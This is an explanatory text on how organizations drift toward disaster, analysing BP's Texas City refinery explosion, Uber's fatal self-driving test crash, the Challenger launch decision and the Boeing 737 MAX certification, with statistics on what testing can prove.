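Rasmussen's model is a picture and can't be used to measure how far an organization is from the edge. He also drew heavily on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, so his evidence leaves out companies that faced the same pressures without drifting. He argued that if an extra precaution had removed the immediate cause of such an accident, another cause would very likely have triggered it later. This is plausible but almost impossible to test. Calling the process "drift" can also excuse people who had a choice.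 When BP told its refineries to cut costs by 25% in 1999, the head of one refinery judged the cut unsafe and refused to make it in full.

The problem is worse for a new kind of machine than Rasmussen's model suggests, because nobody yet knows where the safety boundary is. A crew can't tell whether it is well inside the boundary or one trip from crossing it.

### Texas City

BP took over the Texas City refinery when it merged with the American company Amoco in early 1999. The refinery was already run down. It came close to making the full 25% cut of 1999, partly by spending less on inspection staff, training courses and fire drills. An internal BP analysis in 2002 found that the refinery's annual capital spending had fallen 84% between 1992 and 2000, and its maintenance spending 41% during the 1990s. The analysis tied the plant's poor condition directly to the fall in maintenance spending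 and described a culture that accepted cuts without challenge.

Three workers died in two accidents in 2004. Late that year, BP's refining executives still set a target of another 25% cut for 2005, and the refinery's head got less than half of that cut reversed. A business plan dated March 15, 2005, warned that the site would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months."

Eight days later, operators were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for gasoline. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. The tower's level gauge covered only part of the bottom nine feet. Shortly before the explosion, the control system showed about eight feet of liquid when the real level was 158 feet. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a vent stack. It formed a vapor cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15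 people, all contractors in or near office trailers, and injured 180 others.

The budget was linked to the explosion in several specific ways. The refinery had cut its central training staff from 28 to eight. BP did not assign the extra control room operator that a staffing review had recommended for such restarts, and the operators on duty had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The vent stack was part of a 1950s system with no flare, the burner that safely destroys escaping vapor. In 2002, engineers designing a flare line for a neighboring unit asked whether to make it large enough to serve this one too. A smaller line would save $150,000. The refinery manager approved only the original project and told staff to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases."

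BP rejected the board's account. In EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast*, a company spokesman noted that BP's own investigation had not named budget decisions as root causes. BP could also point out that maintenance spending had risen 33% in 2003 and 2004 and was higher than at similar refineries by an industry benchmark. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board answered that much of the increase went to breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. That is a fair reply, since a neglected plant can cost more to run than a well-maintained one. But BP was right that money does not explain everything. It had put the trailers next to the unit mainly for convenience, and could have emptied them for the restart at very little cost.

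The theory that companies skimp on safety because others will bear the loss also fits BP poorly. The explosion caused more than $1.5 billion in financial losses, and a company of BP's size could expect to pay for much of the damage. The other two kinds of refusal fit BP better, because its executives misread the danger and the managers who made the savings rarely stayed to see the results. Regulators had done little to correct either problem. In the 20 years before the explosion, OSHA recorded at least ten deaths at the refinery and collected $77,860 in penalties from it. After the explosion, OSHA fined BP $21 million.

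The Baker panel looked at all five of BP's US refineries but did not try to determine the root causes of the Texas City explosion. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, its central finding was that BP had greatly reduced injuries to individual workers but had not emphasized process safety, and had read too much into the falling injury rate. The panel found serious process safety problems at every refinery, which makes it harder to treat Texas City as one badly run site. It also faulted BP's directors for not making sure management had an effective system for preventing major accidents.

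OSHA's process safety rule requires companies to review the hazards of a change in equipment or chemicals, but not of a change in budget or staffing. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) called on OSHA to extend the requirement to mergers, reorganizations, downsizing and budget cuts. Companies would then have to record what a cut might do, though they could still make it.

### Uber's test cars

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of safety operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). The car's only operator was watching a video on a mobile device and did not see Herzberg in time.

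The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. According to Smart Cities Dive, the software then repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else, so it could not predict her path. It did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. At the road's speed limit of 45 miles per hour, a car travels about 370 feet in 5.6 seconds but only about 80 feet in 1.2 seconds, which is roughly the distance it needs to stop even if the brakes engage instantly. In any case, KPBS (2019), citing the NTSB's findings, reported that Uber had not designed the braking system to avoid an imminent collision.

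The automatic braking and the human operators were both layers of protection in Rasmussen's sense. Uber had limited the braking, so it depended on a human to prevent a sudden collision, and it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. A single operator costs less, though saving wages may not have been Uber's reason. A second operator might have noticed the video or the pedestrian. Uber later acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' job would be, according to Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). NTSB investigators found that the team running the Arizona tests had no formal safety plan, dedicated safety staff or proper operating procedures. So nobody had the specific job of assessing how the software's limits and the loss of an operator would combine.

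Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed executives and company lawyers to warn that the cars were too often in accidents that damaged them and that some operators seemed poorly trained. The technology news site The Information published his email that December. Five days is too short to show that Uber would have ignored him, but the company could have counted damage to its cars without waiting for an email.

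The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. It lists Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors, and attributes both to an inadequate safety culture. The agency later left culture out of its probable cause for the loss of the Titan submersible, where the physical evidence pointed to a defective hull. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian, Herzberg, and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. If that claim is right, engineers Uber already employed could have fixed the problem.

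### When spending less is right

Executives can reasonably argue against some safety spending because money and engineers' time are limited, and a company that buys a poor precaution may have to give up a better one. In the illustrative calculation, the test would not be worth $30 million even if the company bore the whole loss. Rules can also stay in force after they stop serving their purpose, as the Coast Guard's 150-foot limit for inspected passenger submersibles did.

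Some rules lead companies to spend money on the wrong hazard. In 2002, the Texas City refinery began a project to reduce emissions of benzene, a toxic chemical, and its engineers considered connecting the old vent system to a flare. As the estimated cost rose from $6 million to $89 million, managers narrowed the project to meeting the legal limit for benzene waste. Environmental rules exempted emergency releases, so the relief valves could keep discharging through the open stack.

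Delay can also lead to deaths. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads each year, and if self-driving cars eventually prove safer than human drivers, each year of extra caution will have left some people to die whom the cars could have saved. Nobody will be able to identify these people, just as nobody can identify those whom a precaution saves.

Engineers can also learn faster by breaking things than by analysis. OceanGate's first scale model imploded at less than a third of the depth its engineers had calculated. The test, with nobody aboard, exposed an error in the design or construction that the calculation had missed. Destructive tests like this show people where the boundary is, as Rasmussen recommended.

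The cost argument holds when someone has compared the cost with the danger and the people at risk have had a say. Amoco's 1993 decision not to fund a $400 million program that would have replaced the refinery's vent stacks might meet this standard. If a disaster would cost $1.5 billion, the program would have paid for itself only by lowering the chance of one by more than 25 percentage points, leaving aside the deaths and the program's other benefits. BP's later cuts do not meet the standard, because the company never formally reviewed how they would affect safety.

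The argument is also weaker for a new machine, because without a long record nobody can say whether the probability of a flaw is 5% or 0.5%. The test in the example is worth $20 million at 5% and $2 million at 0.5%. The person who chooses the probability often also controls the budget, which gives them a reason to choose the lower one.

Testing to failure works when the hardware carries nobody and endangers nobody nearby, when it closely resembles what people will later use, and when the company can afford to stop and learn from the failure. OceanGate's scale models met the first condition, but it never tested a model made by the method it used for the final hull. Uber did not meet the first condition because it was testing unfinished software on a public street. With a second operator in each car, the company could have kept finding software mistakes there, with a better chance of catching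 them before they hurt somebody.

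## How did known faults come to seem acceptable before Challenger?

An organization can become dangerous without cutting its budget if it keeps expanding the range of faults it considers acceptable. NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol did this with the space shuttle's booster rockets. On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a booster joint that some engineers had worried about since 1977.

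President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traced the leak to the joint's rubber seals. It also printed long extracts from the testimony, in which managers and engineers gave conflicting accounts of the night before the launch.

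### Two rubber rings

Thiokol built each booster motor in Utah and shipped it in four fueled segments, which workers stacked at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The bottom rim of each segment fitted into a slot in the one below. Two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around this "field joint" to keep the burning gas in, and putty shielded them from the heat.

The motor's pressure had to push the first ring, the primary, into place. At ignition, gas pressed on the putty, the putty compressed the air behind it, and the air forced the ring into the gap between the metal surfaces. If the primary leaked, the secondary ring was meant to seal in the same way.

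The rings had to seal quickly because rising pressure bent the metal surfaces apart and widened the gap between them, an effect called joint rotation. In the joint that failed, the gap could widen by 0.029 inches at the primary ring and 0.017 inches at the secondary, and it reached its full width about 0.6 seconds after ignition.

A warm O-ring springs back quickly after being squeezed, so it can stay in contact with the metal as a joint opens, but a cold one stays flattened for longer. In early 1985, Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates, then separated the plates about as fast as a joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a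 sponge.

The bench test left out the gas pressure that helps push a ring into place, so its results did not mean every launch at 75°F would leak. After the accident, investigators ran tests with pressure, squeezing the rings about as tightly as they thought Challenger's had been. The rings sealed consistently without leaking only at 55°F, and they did not seal at 25°F. The Rogers Commission estimated that the coldest part of the failed joint had been 28°F, give or take five degrees.

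### How erosion became normal

Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but in a 1977 test with pressurized water, the joint opened. Thiokol's engineers did not expect this to cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable." He also wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed, objecting to the design and warning of a catastrophic leak. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either.

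After shuttle flights began in 1981, the joints repeatedly behaved in ways the design did not allow for, and each time managers found reasons to keep flying.

| Date | What engineers found | What managers decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Did not report it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | Tests showed that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had rotated | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule requiring one |
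| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints on one flight | Accepted some erosion on future flights |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed the primary ring in two field joints on the coldest flight so far, and heat had reached a secondary ring | Called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
| April 1985 | In a similar joint at the nozzle, the primary ring had never sealed and the secondary had eroded | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight |

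The original design called for no erosion. By 1984, managers considered erosion safe below a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory, a margin of under 6%. The nozzle ring that failed to seal in April 1985 had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Managers blamed a leak check that had missed a bad seal, and did not ground the shuttle.

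Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, attacked this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion went only a third as deep as the cut needed to make a ring fail. Feynman argued that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a load the designers expected, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all. He also pointed out that the erosion formula came from fitting a curve to scattered data, so actual erosion could easily be twice what it predicted.

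One precaution made the erosion worse. Workers checked the seals before launch by pressurizing the space between the two rings. Putty could hide a leak at low pressure, so NASA raised the test pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and at ignition the holes focused jets of hot gas on the rings. The share of flights with nozzle joint damage rose from 12% to 88%. Both organizations knew about this side effect but accepted it to make sure the rings could seal.

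Warnings lost detail as they moved up through NASA. After the January 1985 flight, Thiokol's 18-page analysis listed low temperature as a factor. By the top-level review, it had been cut to a one-page chart that left out temperature and rated the risk acceptable, partly because the joint had a backup. NASA's records had listed that backup as unreliable since 1982.

Some engineers at Thiokol objected more strongly as 1985 went on. On July 31, Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, that a field joint failure could cause "loss of human life," and asked for a team to fix the problem. Thiokol formed one, but in October Boisjoly complained that management was not supporting it. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report that month with the word "HELP!" He told colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals, though he later conceded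 that he had not told "the right people."

In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, even though the repair work was unfinished. The engineer who drafted the request told the commission that he had done it "because I was asked to do it." NASA's system listed the problem as closed on January 23, five days before the launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, testified that this entry was an error.

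### The teleconference of January 27

On January 27, NASA postponed Challenger's launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected about 22°F overnight and 26°F at launch time. In Utah, Ebeling called a meeting with Boisjoly and other engineers, who were worried because this was far colder than any previous launch. Ebeling then phoned Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster motor project and was at Kennedy for the launch. McDonald said that engineers should make the decision, not program managers, and arranged a teleconference with NASA.

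The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time and linked Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol had faxed charts, some handwritten, on the history of erosion, the bench tests and the likely effects of cold. Boisjoly argued that a cold primary ring would seal late, by which time the joint might have opened too far for the secondary ring to take over. His best evidence was the January 1985 flight, when the joints were at 53°F and the grease between the rings had turned jet black. Lund presented the engineers' conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

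NASA's managers challenged Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. Someone pointed out that soot had also passed the rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak at 53°F had been much worse, but said he could not quantify his concern when asked. Mulloy said Thiokol was trying to create a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might delay the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against it.

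The objections had some basis. NASA officials later said that the engineers' data "didn't hold together," according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The 53°F limit was the temperature of the coldest flight so far, and nobody had shown that the seals failed below it. Mulloy could also cite a test motor fired at 40°F and two laboratory tests in which rings had sealed at 30°F. But workers had smoothed the putty in the test motors before firing them, which may have removed the holes that let gas reach the rings. The 30°F tests also did not use a real joint.

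Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for the boosters, said he could not recommend launching against his engineers' advice. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. In testimony that the Rogers Commission read back at a hearing, McDonald said Thiokol "was directed to reassess all the data." Mulloy denied giving that direction.

During the break, Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive in the room, said the group had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favor of launching. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch.

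The managers reasoned that a primary ring could erode three times as much as in the worst previous case and still seal, and that the secondary ring would hold if the primary failed. This did not address the engineers' main worry, which was that a stiff ring would seal too late, however much rubber it had left. The secondary ring was unreliable when the primary sealed late.

Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove it was ready to fly. That night, he and his colleagues instead tried to prove that the motor would not work, and they could not. He said he did not notice the reversal until several days later.

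During the break, McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy in Florida. McDonald said if something went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the motor's qualified range. But just before the break, McDonald had asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that the secondary ring was in position to seal, and Hardy took this as support for launching.

At about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody did. Kilminster signed the recommendation and faxed it to NASA. Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, that night, but did not tell him about the dispute, which Mulloy considered settled at his own level. Aldrich and the launch director testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, and the launch director said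 he would have stopped the launch if he had known. The Rogers Commission noted that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

### What happened to Boisjoly and McDonald

McDonald alerted the commission to the teleconference, according to the Online Ethics Center. He and Boisjoly testified in February 1986. Thiokol's management then moved McDonald out of his job and cut Boisjoly off from NASA. Later that year, it told Congress that it was proud of the employees who had testified.

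Rogers publicly criticized the company, and a member of Congress proposed barring it from future NASA contracts. Thiokol then put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint, and he stayed with the company until he retired in 2001. Boisjoly went on sick leave with post-traumatic stress in July 1986 and never returned to his job. He sued Thiokol, but a federal court dismissed his claims in 1988. That year, the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility. He spent much of his later career lecturing on engineering ethics.

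### What the temperature data showed

On the night of the teleconference, the participants compared only the flights with O-ring damage. Seven flights had damaged field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Temperature hardly seems to matter in that list, since the coldest and warmest flights each had two damaged joints.

The link between cold and O-ring damage appears only when the undamaged flights are included, because they all launched at 66°F or above. After the accident, the Rogers Commission compared all the flights and found damage on all four launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The boosters from one of those 20 sank, so nobody knows whether they were damaged.

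That leaves 23 flights with known results. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 250 (35 ÷ 8,855). All four cold flights came after NASA had raised the leak-check pressure in the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch, which might also explain their damage. But among the 15 flights tested at that pressure, all four cold ones had damage and only two of the 11 warm ones did. If temperature made no difference, the chance of that is about 1 in 90, so the higher pressure alone does not explain the pattern.

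*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) used data available before the accident to estimate the chance of a catastrophic field joint failure at different temperatures. The estimate was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F, so waiting for a warmer day would have removed most of the risk. These figures are uncertain because no shuttle had flown below 53°F, and the estimate for 31°F extends the trend 22 degrees beyond the data. If the true risk was close to 13%, the launch was still likely to succeed, and if it had, managers could have cited it as proof that cold did not matter.

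In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, blamed the engineers' charts. He argued that the engineers had reached the right conclusion but never plotted damage against temperature for all the flights, which would have made the danger obvious. The philosopher Wade Robison, Boisjoly and two co-authors replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002). They said that Tufte's graph mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, used temperatures the engineers did not have, and combined different kinds of damage, though the engineers were mainly worried about gas blowing past the ring.

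Tufte was right that someone should have analyzed the full record, and the commission also found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done so. But it is unfair to blame this mainly on engineers who learned of the forecast that afternoon and had a few hours to prepare. Thiokol had known since early 1985 that cold might be a factor, so the company had a year to produce the graph Tufte wanted from the engineers that evening. Boisjoly said that he and Thompson had been trying to get more data on cold O-rings since October.

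### Did people break the rules or drift?

The commission blamed a flawed decision process. It said Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers "to accommodate a major customer." *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says the commission saw the disaster as a failure to prevent a predictable accident.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan concluded instead that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures and had not knowingly gambled with lives. Each time the joint did not perform as designed, engineers and managers analyzed the problem, agreed that it was tolerable and recorded their reasons. They then used that decision as the starting point for judging the next problem. Vaughan called this process normalization of deviance. In her account, schedules and tight budgets influenced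 what people regarded as normal, and the division of work kept senior officials from seeing how the evidence had changed.

Much of the evidence supports her. NASA reclassified the joint, issued waivers and reviewed the erosion before flights, and it documented each step. Engineers helped write the justifications. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions, because tests showed that the secondary ring could seal in the first fraction of a second. He also accepted that managers had the right to overrule him.

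But some engineers never accepted the deviance. Ray called the design unacceptable before the shuttle had flown. Boisjoly's July 1985 memo described the policy of flying with the problem as "mistakenly accepted," and Ebeling wanted to stop shipments. Thiokol's engineers explicitly opposed the launch. Vaughan replies that, in NASA's technical culture, engineers had to support their arguments with numbers, and these engineers had only partial data and photographs, so managers could reject their case while believing that they were upholding NASA's standards. That helps explain why Mulloy was unmoved, but not why Thiokol's managers, who had first accepted the engineers' advice, dropped it half an hour later without any new test results.

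The claim that managers followed the rules also needs qualifying. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle program office, but officials there did not know about this one. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected more broadly that Vaughan had substituted culture for power in her explanation. Engineers and managers had worked with the same joint for years, but the managers had the authority to decide on January 27.

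Normalization of deviance explains the years of accepted seal erosion better than it explains the decision the night before launch. By 1986, managers were used to treating damaged seals as routine, which made the engineers' warning easier to dismiss. But the engineers saw the cold forecast as a new danger that they had not accepted. Investigators also used Vaughan's idea after NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

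### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. He thought great care might reduce the failure rate to below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

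Managers and engineers were less clearly divided over the shuttle's main engines, because engineers could also give unrealistic estimates, especially when judging their own company's product. Marshall's engineers estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100. But engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management again said 1 in 100,000.

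The 24 successful flights before Challenger were too few to settle the dispute. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two vehicles, a rate of about 1 in 68 missions, which is slightly worse than the working engineers had estimated.

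## What can testing and certification show about a new design?

The 24 successful flights before Challenger were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. Counting successes is the simplest way to judge a new machine, but engineers can also test it under harsher conditions than it will meet in use, or work out how its parts might fail and what each failure would cause. Certification draws on all these methods and should add a check by someone outside the project.

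### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a machine has the same chance of failing, p, every time someone uses it, and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance that it works n times in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a long run of successes would take surprising luck. Statisticians usually reject any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives:

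p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For long runs, this is roughly 3/n.

| Successful uses in a row | Highest failure rate the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 13 (the Titan's trips to the Titanic) | 21% |
| 24 (the shuttle before Challenger) | 12% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

To establish their estimate of 1 in 100,000 by flying alone, NASA's managers would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

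These limits are worst cases, and the true rate may be much lower. At the shuttle's eventual loss rate of one mission in 68, a vehicle has a 70% chance of completing its first 24 flights. The chance is 79% at the working engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, and almost 100% at the managers' estimate. Because all three chances are high, 24 successes gave people little reason to change their estimates.

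The formula can badly understate the danger when each use damages the machine. A hypothetical hull with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on its first dive, doubling on every dive after that, has a 38% chance of completing 13 dives, so an operator with 13 successes need not have been especially lucky. If it does complete them, its chance of failing on the 14th is 82%, about four times the limit in the table. Once its layers had begun to separate, the Titan probably resembled this hull more than the machine in the formula, with each successful dive weakening it further.

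A track record is also useful only if the next use resembles the earlier ones. The shuttle's 24 earlier flights provided no direct evidence about a launch as cold as Challenger's. A simple count of successes leaves out problems that fell short of failure. WOKV (2025), citing the Coast Guard, reported that the Titan had 70 equipment problems that needed correcting in 2021 and another 48 in 2022, yet every trip to the wreck in those years counts as a success.

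### From requirements to approval

In the United States, a manufacturer cannot sell an airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The process starts with requirements, many of which regulators wrote in response to accidents. Engineers then examine how each system could fail and how bad the result would be. Failures with worse results must be rarer. For a failure that could destroy an airliner, US guidance sets a target of about one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without such a failure to confirm that a design meets this target.

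Engineers calculate the risk from the reliability of the parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will both fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers test the assumptions behind these calculations, for example by bending a wing until it breaks or putting pilots through simulated failures. The regulator then reviews the evidence and decides whether the design complies.

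The calculation goes wrong if engineers leave out a type of failure, misjudge its effects, or treat two parts as independent when the same ice could disable both. Accidents have exposed many of these mistakes in familiar designs, but not in new ones. The FAA can write special conditions for features that its rules do not cover, but it depends heavily on the applicant to explain what could go wrong.

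In 2013, regulators grounded Boeing's 787 airliner worldwide after its lithium batteries caught fire twice. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, the NTSB found that Boeing had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA's review had missed the omission. The aircraft stayed grounded for three and a half months, until Boeing enclosed the battery in a titanium box.

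US law lets the FAA authorize a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, and aviation authorities in other countries also delegate such approvals. The FAA has delegated more as aircraft have become more complex. Under a program it set up in 2005, company representatives were to handle well-understood, low-risk features, while FAA staff stayed directly involved with novel and safety-critical ones.

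Delegation makes sense because Boeing's engineers know Boeing's aircraft better than a government inspector could, but they also depend on Boeing for pay and promotion. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure," and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Delegation also works only if somebody correctly identifies which features are new. A company that presents a new feature as an extension of an old one can keep it out of the FAA's closest review.

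### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an airliner it had first approved in 1967. Boeing developed the MAX under intense pressure to compete with Airbus' A320neo. The MAX's larger engines and their position affected its stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

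The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and do it again after the pilots had corrected it.

MCAS pushed the nose down on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta on October 28, 2018, after a mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day, a different crew struggled as MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

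On March 10, 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings soon after takeoff. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within about six minutes, killing all 157 people aboard.

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with an MCAS malfunction, and federal guidance assumed they would respond within four seconds. In a simulator test in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds and described the result as "catastrophic." The test exposed a dangerous assumption while everyone was still on the ground, but Boeing kept the assumption. It recorded the pilot's result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of the employees authorized to represent the FAA knew about it. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency, and Boeing said no rule required it to.

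Training costs gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS. In a 2011 contract, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737 to the MAX. By January 2017, Southwest had firm orders for 200 of the aircraft and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, emphasizing MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact." Boeing's staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and an authorized representative agreed.

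In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a version of the MCAS software with more power to move the stabilizer at low speeds. Boeing did not reassess what would happen if part of the revised system failed, so its safety analysis covered a weaker system than the one it sold. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Transportation Committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

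Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the change, later said he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had responded so slowly. Others at Boeing had raised some of these issues. In 2015, an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty readings. His colleagues discounted them, and he did not tell the FAA.

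A warning that should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. It did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the Lion Air crash.

The Ethiopian crew correctly diagnosed the problem and still could not save the aircraft, which is strong evidence against treating pilots as a sufficient safeguard. Some commentators blamed the pilots and airlines, and Lion Air did have failings. The safe landing in Jakarta showed that a crew could recover, but that crew had help from a third pilot, and Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

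In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it three days after the second crash. Boeing later redesigned MCAS so that it used both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly, and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

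Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The House report treats this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, but the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) describes MCAS's reliance on one sensor as contrary to an FAA requirement. The FAA needed to enforce its rules better if the design broke one, whereas the rules themselves needed changing if the design complied. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because how reliable a system must be depends on how dangerous engineers judge its failure to be, and Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical.

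### Two warnings from Boeing staff

Curtis Ewbank, an engineer whom the House report does not name, wanted the 737 to have synthetic airspeed, a system Boeing already used on the 787. It estimates the aircraft's speed from GPS, angle of attack and other data, giving pilots a backup if the normal instruments fail. It can also help reveal a faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

In 2013, a Boeing technical pilot warned that making the system standard would "likely jeopardize" the program's goal of avoiding simulator training. An internal Boeing document recommended the system the following year. Ewbank alleged in a complaint that managers were presented with the idea three times and rejected it over cost and training. He later told a Senate committee that his manager had said, "People have to die before Boeing will change things."

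Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, said he had not known about the proposal. He added that Boeing sometimes turned down changes because of cost or schedule, or because the function was not required. Synthetic airspeed might have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor had failed. It is less likely to have changed the outcome in Ethiopia, where the pilots had already identified the problem.

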